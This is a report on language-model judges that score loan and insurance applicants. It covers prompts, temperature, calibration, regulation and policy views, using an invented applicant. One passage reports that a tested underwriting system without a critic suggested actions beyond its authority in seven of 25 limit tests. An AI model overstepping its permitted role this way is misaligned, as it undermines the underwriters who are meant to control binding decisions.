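# Language-model judges as scoring instruments for credit and insurance applicants: reliability and auditability

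## How a language model scores an applicant

A language-model judge is a language model instructed to read a case and return a score, a verdict or a ranking. Developers train the underlying model on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model is general-purpose, so one that drafts letters or writes computer code will also rate a loan application from 0 to 100 on request. Researchers have studied such judges mainly on essays and on the answers of other language models. Underwriting, which means deciding whom to lend to or insure and on what terms, is related work because it consists largely of reading files against written criteria.

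An applicant's score depends on the language model and on the software that prepares its input and interprets its output. Choices made in that software can change the score even when the applicant's circumstances have not changed. This section uses an invented applicant, Maria Keller, to identify those choices. Her figures come from the credit prompt given to 18 models in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026). She wants an unsecured loan of USD 10,000 over 36 months. She has held a full-time job for three years, earns USD 50,000 a year before tax, and pays USD 500 a month on existing debts. She has a credit score of 680 and USD 5,000 in savings, and she has not missed a payment in five years.

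### From file to decision

This kind of language model works on text, so the lender's software must first turn Keller's file into text. Her income may be in a database field, her payslips in a scan, and her reason for borrowing in a box she filled in herself. Somebody has to decide whether the figures appear as a list or a paragraph, in what order, and whether an empty field is written as "unknown" or left out. Her own sentences may go in as she typed them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on influences that models leave out of their stated reasoning, gives an example with two versions of one loan application that contain the same financial details. The model rejected the version full of grammatical errors, with the stated reason that the credit score was too low, and approved the version in flawless English. One pair of answers cannot show whether grammar or chance caused the difference,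 but it does show that a text contains more than the facts the lender meant to pass on.

The software then joins Keller's text to the lender's instructions to form the prompt. Chupilkin's short prompt gives the model the role of a credit evaluator at a bank, lists the facts, and explains only the ends of the scale, where 0 means definitely reject and 100 means definitely approve. A longer prompt would include a rubric, the written criteria for what each score stands for. The insurance experiment in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) drew on a 143-page guidebook with rules for 127 types of small business.

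Both the wording and the content of a prompt affect the score. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts built from loan records, one of which asks the model to answer as four credit experts working together. Changing the perspective from which the model answered, while giving it the same information, improved its predictions, and adding the forecast of a conventional machine-learning model improved them further. These gains help the lender more than Keller, since predictions can improve across a whole set of loans while some individual scores become less accurate.

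The prompt also fixes the output scale, the set of answers the model may give. Keller's lender asks for a number from 0 to 100. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asks models for a probability of full repayment between 0 and 1 and a brief explanation. Richardson and colleagues allow three answers: accept, reject or refer to a person.

The model then generates its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step. Anything the model writes before the score can therefore affect the score, but an explanation written afterwards cannot.

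A small program called a parser then extracts the number from the reply. Keller's lender, like Chupilkin, asks for only a machine-readable object such as `{"score": 78}`. Not every reply is this simple, so the parser needs a rule for the rest. Chupilkin rounded fractional scores to whole numbers, which turns 74.6 into 75, whereas a parser that drops the decimals would make it 74. Richardson and colleagues sent any reply their software could not parse reliably to human review; a careless design might count it as a refusal.

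The last step is to apply the cut-off, the lowest score the lender accepts. At a cut-off of 75, Keller's 78 gets her the loan with only three points to spare. Most applicants like her would also have little room. The 18 models Chupilkin tested gave an average of 77.29 to applicants with exactly these finances, whose race, sex, age, citizenship and education he varied. The cut-off is a business decision about the relative cost of bad loans, lost customers and staff time, and no property of the model determines it.

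Richardson and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the software around a model can affect its decisions. They ran 635 invented applications through three workflows and two models, and compared the decisions with answers that human reviewers had checked. With a single prompt, the smaller model (gpt-4o-mini) decided 73.4% of cases correctly and the larger one (gpt-5.2) 77.6%. A workflow with separate steps for finding rules, looking up missing facts and checking the logic raised those figures to 85.1% and 86.5%, so changing the workflow made more difference than changing the model. The gap between workflows was widest in cases where the decisive fact could not be found and the right answer was to refer the case. The larger model decided 56.7% of these correctly with one prompt and 84.3% with the full workflow. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the percentages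 are more out of date than the comparison between changing the workflow and changing the model.

### Temperature

Temperature is the setting that controls how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. If the model assigns each candidate token *i* a raw value *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of picking it at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low *T* increases the differences in probability between candidate tokens, and a high *T* reduces them. The formula doesn't apply when *T* is zero, so the software picks the most probable token.

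Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model gives Keller a score of 78 with a probability of 60% and 72 with a probability of 40%. With the cut-off at 75, the lender would refuse her in four runs out of ten. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and the lender would refuse her in about three. At zero, she gets 78 every time, which hides the underlying 40% probability of 72. If a reworded instruction shifts the underlying probabilities to 49% for 78 and 51% for 72, every run at temperature zero returns 72, and her refusal looks as certain as her acceptance did.

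Richardson and colleagues set the temperature to zero "to reduce randomness", though tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change the result when two options are nearly tied. Chupilkin instead left the temperature at each provider's default and asked for every rating ten times. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of research funding rather than credit, uses the spread of repeated scores to gauge how certain the model is, and averages up to ten scores from slightly reworded prompts. In the example, Keller's long-run average would be 75.6, enough for acceptance by a little over half a point.

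### The scorecard

Most lenders already have a scoring instrument that works quite differently. A scorecard is a conventional statistical model with fixed inputs and weights. In the classic version the lender takes past loans, records which ones borrowers repaid, and fits an equation of the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

where *p* is the probability of repayment, the *x*'s are facts about the applicant and the *b*'s are the weights. Analysts then convert the weights into points. An invented scorecard small enough to print in full might look like this:

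| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Credit score | below 620: 0; 620–679: 15; 680–739: 30; 740 or more: 40 |
| Time in current job | under 1 year: 0; 1 to 4 years: 10; more than 4 years: 15 |
| Debt payments as a share of gross income | over 35%: 0; 20–35%: 10; under 20%: 20 |
| Late payments in the past five years | two or more: 0; one: 8; none: 20 |

Keller's debt payments come to 12% of her income, so she gets 30, 10, 20 and 20 points, for a total of 80. Anyone with the table will reach the same total, now or in ten years. If the cut-off is 70 and her credit score drops one point to 679, her total falls to 65 and she fails. That is harsh, but the lender can show that she failed because the lower credit score lost her 15 points. Newer machine-learning models, such as those that combine hundreds of decision trees, are too large to fit on a page, but they still take a fixed list of inputs and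 return the same output for the same file until somebody retrains them.

A language model's score depends on the lender's prompt and on the model's billions of numerical weights. The lender can print the prompt, but it often does not hold the weights, none of which stands for income or late payments. The *Special topic* on artificial intelligence from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, reports that most responding banks in 2024 survey data used third-party services for general-purpose AI, mainly over cloud connections to large model developers.

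A language model can use facts that no one has entered in a field. One of Richardson and colleagues' invented shops leases 12,000 square feet and uses "the front half" for groceries, but under the guidebook, a grocery area must be smaller than 5,000 square feet. A rule engine can apply that limit once someone enters 6,000, whereas a language model can work out the figure from the sentence, although the larger model they tested got only 70.1% of such multi-step cases right with a single prompt. They therefore treat rules and language models as complements, with the model extracting facts from messy text and explicit rules making the decision where the rules are clear.

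### One applicant, two, or many

Keller's lender scores her without comparing her with other applicants. A judge can also compare two files and pick the better risk, or rank a whole batch. People who evaluate language models often use comparison, partly because the model doesn't have to decide what a score of 78 means. Comparing each of *n* applicants with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, or 4,950 for a hundred applicants. Putting all hundred in one prompt avoids this, but the prompt becomes very long, and the order of the files may also affect the result.

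A more basic difficulty for lending is that comparing applicants produces a ranking, and each applicant's rank depends on who else applied. With the same file, Keller might rank above everyone who applied on Monday and below half of those who applied on Tuesday. Ranking suits a lender with a fixed sum to distribute among known applicants, but a bank that answers applications as they arrive needs either a score with a stable meaning or a fixed set of reference cases to compare each new applicant with.

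### A bathroom scale that reads five kilos heavy

A bathroom scale that shows 75 kilos every morning for a person who weighs 70 is highly reliable, because its reading stays the same when things that should not matter, such as the day of the week, change. It also has a constant error of 5 kilos. The corresponding fault in a judge is severity, a steady tendency to score lower or higher than a reference on the same cases.

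A scale that reads five kilos too high still shows correctly which of two people is heavier. But if it is used to enforce a 75-kilo limit on a ladder, it will turn away everyone between 70 and 75 kilos who could have climbed it safely. A judge that scores five points below the reference wrongly turns away Keller in the same way, because Keller's 78 becomes a 73. Subtracting five kilos corrects the scale, and calibration can correct the judge similarly, by adjusting its scores using cases whose reference score is known. This works only if the error stays constant. No single correction would fix a scale that showed 66, then 74, then 71 kilos for the same person.

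A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Even a perfectly accurate scale is a poor measure of fitness. The validity of a credit score depends on how well it predicts repayment, and that of an insurance score on how well it predicts claims. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* and *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* both test something like this by comparing model outputs with recorded loan outcomes. Richardson and colleagues measured agreement with a guidebook, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the guidebook identifies the businesses that later make claims.

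### Regulated decisions

A decision is regulated when the law attaches duties to it, such as rules on the grounds a firm may use and on what it must tell the people it turns down. Consumer lending is a clear case. In the United States, a refused applicant is entitled to reasons. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) quotes the mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak, who says that "The AI said so" is not an adequate reason.

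### What lenders and insurers were using in 2026

Much of the news about AI in lending concerns older technology. In the EBA's 2024 data, most EU banks used methods such as regression, decision trees and neural networks, and credit scoring was among the established uses. About 40% also used general-purpose AI, the category that includes language models, but mainly for customer support and internal processes, and the EBA observed that banks did not then consider it robust enough for other work. A year later, EBA (2025) reported that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in consumer-facing processes, with fraud alerts among the most common uses. The EBA has included general-purpose AI in its survey of banks since September 2023. In the spring 2026 edition, EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026), it asks which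 techniques a bank uses for credit scoring and lists supervised learning and general-purpose AI as separate answers.

EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the EU's insurance authority, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. Mitton and Smith's law-firm summary, *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026), reports that 64% of the uses were internal and that insurers were reluctant to let systems act without a person involved. The internal uses come close to scoring. XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026) mentions underwriting support alongside data extraction and document processing, and DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) lists support for decision-making. "Support" can cover anything from a summary to a recommendation that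 an underwriter rarely overrules.

The American evidence is mostly trade reporting. In May, US Bank, CoBank and the mortgage lender Rocket described uses of generative AI that Crosman (2026), in *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, judged more practical than transformational. In a pilot, Customers Bank, in Pennsylvania, cut the closing time of commercial loans from the usual 30 to 60 days to seven, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026), but the faster closing is little evidence of who or what assessed the risk. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports most directly that banks are letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. The report is still weak evidence that language models produce the scores, because a language model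 would draft the memos but an older statistical model may still score the borrowers.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, now ask in routine examinations how banks use AI in lending, according to a June Reuters report cited by Sexton. In insurance, a study by MIT and the Society of Actuaries found that generative AI is straining governance frameworks built for deterministic models, which always return the same output for the same input. Rosanes (2026) reported the finding in December in *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates*.

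## Three views on letting language models score applicants

Lenders and insurers already have routines for controlling their scorecards, and much of the argument about language-model judges is over whether those routines are enough. Bankers and some of their regulators think they are, provided a firm takes more care where an error would do more harm. Researchers in measurement, the field behind examinations and psychological tests, would allow a language-model judge only if it were calibrated and its error published. Consumer and civil-rights groups oppose any refusal made without specific reasons and an independent audit. These conditions would still allow a model to read documents while a scorecard or a person decides, and some engineers already design underwriting systems that way.

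### Ordinary risk management

Banks oversee their models through a routine called model risk management. Every model has a named owner, an independent reviewer validates it before use, and staff monitor its performance against set thresholds. US regulators issued guidance on this in 2011, after the financial crisis had exposed risk models that badly underestimated how losses move together. In April 2026 they replaced it with a more flexible version, which excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Six months earlier, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had said that a lack of regulatory clarity helped create barriers to AI.

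Supporters still expect banks to act despite the omission. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a column in American Banker, argues that a bank's existing duties to manage risk cover generative AI, and that refusing to use it is also a risk. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure such systems operate safely. Scrutiny would rise with the possible harm, so a bank would examine a language-model judge that refuses mortgages much more closely than a program that summarizes meetings. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework under which examiners would do the same.

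Supporters can also point out that the people who would otherwise score applicants disagree with one another. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested a language model on 500 insurance cases. A panel of experienced underwriters provided the correct answers, and a senior reviewer had to settle the cases on which they differed. The underwriters' files scored 62% for completeness of evidence, against 91% for the best version of the AI system.

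Critics accept part of this. Kelleher and LeFlore (2026), in *AI, the Economy, and You*, write for Better Markets, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation. They agree that AI can reduce discrimination caused by human bias, and that people can audit and test AI in ways they cannot test one another. They cite a finding by Berkeley researchers that financial technology lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders on mortgage rates for minority borrowers. That finding concerns the effect of removing the face-to-face meeting and gives no direct evidence on language models.

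Human inconsistency has one advantage for applicants, since another underwriter may take a different view. If many lenders buy the same model, an applicant it misjudges will meet the same error at each of them. Better Markets (2026) quotes a Federal Reserve warning to Congress about such a "monoculture of models".

A second argument for using the models is that they can read information that a scorecard leaves out. In one of Roy and Singh's cases, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. A scorecard with a box for alcohol would have recorded "no". The language model also missed the contradiction on its first reading, and found it only after a second copy of the model criticized the draft.

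Some people pay their rent and bills on time but have never had a loan or a credit card, so lenders learn little about them from a conventional score and call them "thin file" applicants. In a speech on July 14, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said AI could widen their access to credit as lenders draw on more kinds of data. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reported that she wanted banks to decide for themselves how best to use the technology. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, has found that these additional data can significantly improve predictions of default, especially for underserved groups.

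Both statements appear in International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026). It describes software that turns twelve months of bank transactions into variables such as average income, how much income varies, the number of overdrafts and the money left after essentials. The model then compares the applicant with past borrowers whose repayments the lender knows. Because this is a scorecard with more inputs, the article supports using new data but not having a general-purpose language model return the score. The new data also has risks. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

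The bankers' case is weakest on what "ordinary" model risk management would mean here. That approach relies on validation before use, which even the columnist who defends it calls "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors keep updating and staff keep putting to new uses. This is too pessimistic for a judge with one fixed task, which a lender can test on old files, but regulators have not said what such a test should contain. The other American Banker columnist approves of dropping rules that did not fit language models but objects that nothing replaced them. The gap would matter less if banks were filling it themselves, but PYMNTS found that their own rules often lag too.

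If a bank scales its effort to the consequences of a mistake, it also matters who suffers them. A bank finds out that it wrongly accepted a borrower when the payments stop. But when it wrongly refuses one, it loses a little interest and never learns of the mistake, while the applicant loses the loan. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore put too little effort into finding wrongful refusals.

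### A measuring instrument with a published error

Measurement researchers would want to know the size of a judge's error, in points, before discussing how well a bank manages it. An applicant's score can be written as

$$s_i = r_i + b + e_i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the judge's score for applicant *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reference score, *b* is the judge's severity, which is the same for everyone and negative for a harsh judge, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the remaining error on that file. Developers often vouch for a judge by reporting how well it agrees with human experts. One common statistic, the correlation, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The value of *b* has no effect on it at all.

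Suppose that 1,000 applicants have reference scores spread evenly over the whole numbers from 51 to 100, with 20 people at each score, and that the judge marks everyone five points too low. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores is 1. With a cut-off of 75, 520 applicants qualify on the reference scores but only 420 on the judge's. The two sets of scores lead to the same decision for 90% of applicants, but all 100 disagreements are refusals of people who should have had the loan, nearly a fifth of the 520 who qualified.

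In Roy and Singh's headline result, the share of decisions that matched the experts' rose from 92% to 96% when they added the second copy of the model as a critic. Without the critic, the roughly 40 errors included 18 risky businesses that the model would have insured and about 10 sound ones that it would have turned away. With the critic, there were about five of each. The critic therefore seems to have made the model stricter as well as more accurate. An insurer would want to know that before relying on it, because insuring a bad risk and losing a good customer have very different costs.

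To meet the researchers' standard, a lender would calibrate the judge by subtracting its average error, *b*, from each score, and publish the typical size of the error that remained. If that were four points, Maria Keller's score of 78 would be less than one typical error above the cut-off of 75, and the lender would have good reason to have a person review her file. The lender would also need to estimate *b* separately for each protected group, because a judge with no error on average can still score one group three points too low and another group of the same size three points too high.

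Most of the evidence for this position comes from essay grading, where trained markers can grade the same essays as the model, and none of it shows how large the errors are on loan files. Lenders also lack an equally convenient reference. Calibrating a judge to a lender's underwriters builds the underwriters' inconsistencies and prejudices into the correction. Repayment is a better reference, but lenders can observe it only after months or years, and only for people who got a loan. The vendor may also change the model in the meantime, so the lender would have to rescore a fixed set of cases, called an anchor set, at intervals to check whether the published error still holds.

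Even if the judge's error were small and stable, Keller could be refused and still have no idea what to change before she applies again.

### No refusal without reasons and an audit

In an August 2026 response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets argued that lenders should not use an AI system for underwriting if it cannot produce a specific and accurate reason for refusing someone. The group argues that US law already requires this and that a model's complexity is no excuse. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) answered the same request and also argued that AI does not change the need for strong consumer protection.

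"Specific" and "accurate" are separate requirements. "Your debt payments are too high" is specific, but it is accurate only if the debt payments lowered the score. A language model can write a specific reason for any decision, so accuracy is much harder to achieve.

Better Markets would make the lender prove before deployment that its system can give accurate reasons, instead of leaving refused applicants to show afterwards that it cannot. Before using a model, a lender would also have to

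- test whether its results differ between protected groups,
- check every input for links to protected traits, and
- look for a less discriminatory alternative and adopt it if it is materially better.

Afterwards the lender would monitor outcomes, submit to independent audits, and keep the inputs, model versions and decision records needed to reconstruct any individual decision. A named person at the lender would be accountable for the system. Applicants would learn that AI had played a material part in the decision and have a workable way to contest errors.

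The group returned to the subject in November with a report calling for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), a fact sheet that followed within days criticizes the OCC for ignoring the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, the kind of error that costs a bank least.

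Its evidence consists mainly of cases involving older kinds of models. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who had found that the company's underwriting model discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. The model used the default rate at each applicant's college, which penalized graduates of historically Black colleges even when they had strong credit scores. The law firm Relman Colfax, which spent years as an independent monitor of the AI lender Upstart, found gaps in approval rates for Black applicants that were "statistically and practically significant". Upstart declined to adopt an alternative model that would have reduced them.

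Better Markets also relies on a 2025 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publication, but its documents differ on what the Bureau found. Kelleher and LeFlore describe unequal outcomes at credit card and auto lenders that had no means of detecting them, while the August submission describes refusals that banks could not explain. Both accounts may be correct, but only the submission's account supports the demand for reasons.

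In the Earnest case, investigators could point to a particular input. A language model that reads a whole application has no list of separate inputs to check, and a college's name may appear in a sentence about the applicant's career. This strengthens the case for an audit but makes the audit harder to do. There is also some evidence of bias in language models. A letter to Senate leaders from Common Cause and others (2026) cites National Fair Housing Alliance research that found leading commercial models steered Black homebuyers toward areas with fewer economic opportunities. That research tested housing advice, not credit decisions.

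Some supporters of AI lending agree with part of this position. In an undated joint letter on fair lending on Upstart's website, the NCRC Innovation Council says AI models could improve access to credit, but adds that people inside and outside a lender must be able to understand how a model works.

#### A model that cannot issue a policy

Roy and Singh's system shows how an insurer might use a language model without letting it decide. Both parts of it run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken. The work goes as follows:

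1. The model reads the submission and the relevant parts of the insurer's guidelines, then drafts a recommendation to insure, decline or refer. It must cite a source for each supporting fact and list anything unresolved.
2. A second copy of the model, the critic, acts as a skeptical reviewer. It checks the stated facts against the file, looks for breaches of the guidelines and tries at least one hypothetical that might overturn the conclusion.
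3. The first copy revises its draft once.
4. An underwriter accepts, changes or overrules the recommendation, and the system logs the decision along with the model's analysis.

The output format has no field for a binding action, so only the underwriter can start a policy or refuse an applicant.

The critic helped most with difficult files. It raised agreement with the experts from 85% to 93% on the 150 complex cases, but changed it by only one point on the 100 simple ones. Unsupported statements, such as a claim that a building had a monitored alarm when the file did not mention one, fell from 11.3% of cases to 3.8%. When Roy and Singh planted contradictions in 30 files, the system flagged 27 of them with the critic and 13 without. The critic raised the cost of a case from $0.29 to $0.55, a trivial increase compared with the cost of an underwriter's time.

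These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The cases were curated and tested against one insurer's guidelines, and Roy and Singh treat the results as an upper limit on what an insurer should expect in practice. They measured agreement with underwriters and did not follow the policies to see which ones led to claims.

It is also unclear how much of the decision the person still makes. Underwriting a case by hand took a median of two hours, whereas reviewing the model's recommendation took five to ten minutes. That may be enough time to check a well-sourced summary, or only enough to accept it without checking. Roy and Singh warn that underwriters may rely on the system too much, and recommend periodic audits that compare how often they accept its recommendations with how often those are right. The missing output field does not prevent this overreliance. In 25 tests of the system's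 limits, the version without a critic suggested actions beyond its authority seven times, and a hurried underwriter might have carried them out even though the system could not.

Waiting for reasons and audits also has a downside. Kelleher and LeFlore acknowledge that lending based on income and spending could help tens of millions of Americans with little or no credit history. A ban on language-model scores would do these people very little harm if lenders can help them using a scorecard and a model that only extracts figures. But if the score reflects signs of creditworthiness that no list of fields can capture, some of them will go without loans until the lender can explain the score.

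### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, but a good deal of it depends on facts that researchers can check, such as how far scores move when nothing relevant has changed. If Keller's 78 stays between 77 and 79 when the lender rewords its instructions and after each model update, a bank's usual checks may be adequate. If it ranges from 68 to 85, a lender that has not measured this variation does not know how much of the score reflects the applicant.

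Variation in an applicant's score matters most near the cut-off. If the cut-off is below 88, an applicant whose score varies between 88 and 96 gets the loan every time. The same instability could therefore be harmless for one lender and decide thousands of cases for another, depending on how many applicants score near the cut-off. The argument for ordinary risk management holds only if the instability changes few outcomes, or mainly those that a person will review anyway.

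Equal treatment needs a separate test, because a judge can give consistent scores and still rate one group less favorably. Calibration could correct a gap of a few points if the gap stayed constant, but that would not satisfy Better Markets if a less discriminatory model were available.

Whether a model's stated reasons are true matters most to people who would forbid unexplained refusals. If a lender could show that the reasons its judge gives are the ones that affected the score, they would drop much of their objection to letting it score applicants, subject to the audit. If nobody can show this, they would still reject even a very precise judge.

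Finally, the three camps would rely on different people to do the checking. Ordinary risk management relies on a bank's own validators and on government examiners. Publishing a judge's error would let outsiders compare it with other judges, but they would have to trust the lender's measurements unless they could repeat them. Better Markets wants independent auditors with enough records to reconstruct individual decisions. Consumer Reports, which published *New Report*, has announced its own standard for evaluating AI in consumer finance. Any of these checkers may also need cooperation from the language model's vendor, which often holds the weights and decides how long an old version remains available.

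## Prompt wording and the layout of the application file

Anyone checking a judge, inside or outside the lender, can start by rewording the prompt and scoring the same file again. Suppose Maria Keller's lender replaces "Assess how creditworthy this applicant is" with "Judge this applicant's creditworthiness". A loan officer would read both as the same request, but a language model may score the file 78 with the first wording and 72 with the second.

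This can happen because every token of the prompt enters the calculation of the score. The two sentences are different inputs, and the model computes a separate set of probabilities for each. Nothing in its training forces the two sets to match. For a text made up of the tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>n</sub>*, developers adjust the model's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

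which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually came next. No part of this sum compares the answers to two phrasings of one question. Models usually do answer paraphrases alike, since sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar continuations in the training text, and later rounds of training can strengthen the tendency. It remains a tendency, and it can fail for any particular pair of sentences.

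Giving every applicant the same prompt puts nobody at a disadvantage if a new wording would move all scores by the same amount, since calibration can correct that shift. But if the new wording takes six points off Keller's score and adds four to her neighbor's, it changes which of them gets the loan.

### Turning a table into text

The lender's software also has to choose a layout for the facts. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested seven layouts on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Five of them would present part of Keller's file roughly like this:

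| Layout | Keller's file |
|---|---|
| JSON | `{income: 50000, years in job: 3, credit score: 680}` |
| List | - income: 50000<br>- years in job: 3<br>- credit score: 680 |
| GReaT | income is 50000, years in job is 3, credit score is 680 |
| Text | The income is 50000. The years in job is 3. The credit score is 680. |
| LIFT | An applicant with a credit score of 680 has held her job for three years and earns 50,000 a year. |

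The GReaT and LIFT layouts are named after the methods that introduced them. The other two layouts were HTML and LaTeX, the markup languages used for tables in web pages and scientific papers.

The datasets held between 614 and 1,451 loans each, and Azime and colleagues kept back a fifth of each for testing. They used ten open models, whose weights anyone can download: eight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, and two of FinMA, a smaller model with extra training on financial text. For each country they wrote three versions of the instructions, all asking whether the person was likely to repay. They measured accuracy by the F1 score,

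$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where, for the answer "will repay", *P* is the share of the model's "will repay" answers that were right and *R* is the share of actual repayers it identified. They computed the same figure for "will not repay" and averaged the two, giving more weight to the commoner outcome.

With the JSON layout, none of the ten models did as well as a logistic regression, the kind of equation behind a classic scorecard, even though Azime and colleagues fitted the regression with default settings. Many models approved or refused nearly everyone. With other layouts, a few models slightly beat the regression, using GReaT on the Ghanaian data and List or Text on the German data. The larger instruction-trained Gemma also slightly beat it on the American data. No layout was best throughout. LIFT, which reads most like ordinary English, gave the larger instruction-trained Llama its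 best result on the Ghanaian data, but apart from JSON it was the only layout with which the larger Gemma did not beat the regression on the American data. The choice among three versions of the instructions made little difference on the Ghanaian and American data and much more on the German data.

Adding solved cases to the prompt improved accuracy by 4.9% to 59.6%, and most of the gain came from the first two cases. Differences between layouts were modest in these runs.

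Azime and colleagues also compared approval rates for men and women among people who should have been approved. GReaT and LIFT, which often raised accuracy, tended to widen this gender gap. With JSON, the gap reached 17 percentage points for the larger Gemma on the American data and 16 for one FinMA model on the German data, while the regression's largest gap was 8. The test sets were so small, however, that random guessing produced a gap of 38 points on the German data and 35 on the American. The study is therefore much better evidence that layout affects accuracy than that any layout favors one sex.

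The Ghanaian file records whether the bank granted the loan, so a high score there means agreement with a bank that had its own faults. When Azime and colleagues looked for the words that had influenced the models' answers, the American results pointed to Loan_ID, the record's serial number. They call this analysis inconclusive, but a serial number does not belong in a credit prompt anyway. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) cites earlier research by Ono and Lee that supports pruning the file. They found that choosing which facts to include helped more consistently than rescaling numbers or filling in missing values.

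Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and newer results have superseded the comparison with logistic regression. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* found that GPT's predictions on loans from LendingClub, an American online lending platform, were on a par with those of purpose-built machine-learning models and contained information those models had missed. The advice in *Accept or Deny?* is less dated. Azime and colleagues recommend that lenders keep a validated statistical model as the baseline, treat a language model's answer only as support until it beats that baseline on accuracy and fairness, and test several layouts during and after deployment.

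Layout may also matter less than their results suggest. *Do You Even Need More Data? (2026)* ranked five layouts on 32 sets of tabular data, using mostly newer models. The best layout finished only 1 to 1.5 places above the worst on average, and layout affected accuracy less than a fuller prompt or more solved examples did. A lender's choice of layout may therefore make little difference to average accuracy, but it can still change many individual decisions. If a new layout corrects 20 wrong decisions and gets 20 previously right ones wrong, accuracy stays the same but 40 applicants get a different answer.

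One explanation for layout effects is the distance between related items in the text. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve (2026)* reports that the model made different mistakes on the same table and question depending on whether the text ran row by row or column by column. It recovered a relation more reliably when the two items were close together. If Keller's file lists twenty column headings and then twenty values, "680" is far from "credit score". Writing each label next to its value avoids the problem without any drawback. For looking up exact figures in a large table, the paper recommends an ordinary database query where possible.

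### Rewording the instructions

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, tested a current small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on a case with only one right answer. A borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 on debts and has missed no payments. The prompt defines medium risk as debt payments between 30% and 50% of income, so this borrower, at 40%, is medium risk. The researchers, who work at a bank and an insurer, worded the question five ways and ran each version 100 times at several temperatures. In some runs the model answered "High risk". Telling it to review the ratio before answering did not eliminate the errors, and some rewordings produced more of them.

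One version asked for the label first and the explanation after it. The model sometimes wrote "High risk", worked out the 40%, and then corrected itself to "Medium risk", even though the arithmetic was easy and the rules were in the prompt. A parser that took the first label would have recorded the wrong answer in those runs, though someone reading the full replies would have marked every run correct. The five questions are not strict paraphrases, since only some ask for a calculation, and a test on one borrower cannot show how common such errors are.

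To put a number on a change of wording, Garcia-Lorite and Merino use the total variation distance,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* are the shares of runs that give answer *i* under the two wordings. If Keller gets 78 in 60% of runs under one wording and 49% under another, and 72 in the rest, the distance is 0.11. The new wording has moved 11% of the runs from one score to the other. A lender can calculate this without access to the model's weights, but it needs repeated runs at a temperature above zero.

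#### Treating each wording as an exam question

Distances of this kind show that scores moved without showing how. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from school testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Each wording of the judge's instructions plays the part of a question, and each text under assessment plays the part of a pupil. Their version, the graded response model, handles scores with several levels:

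$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

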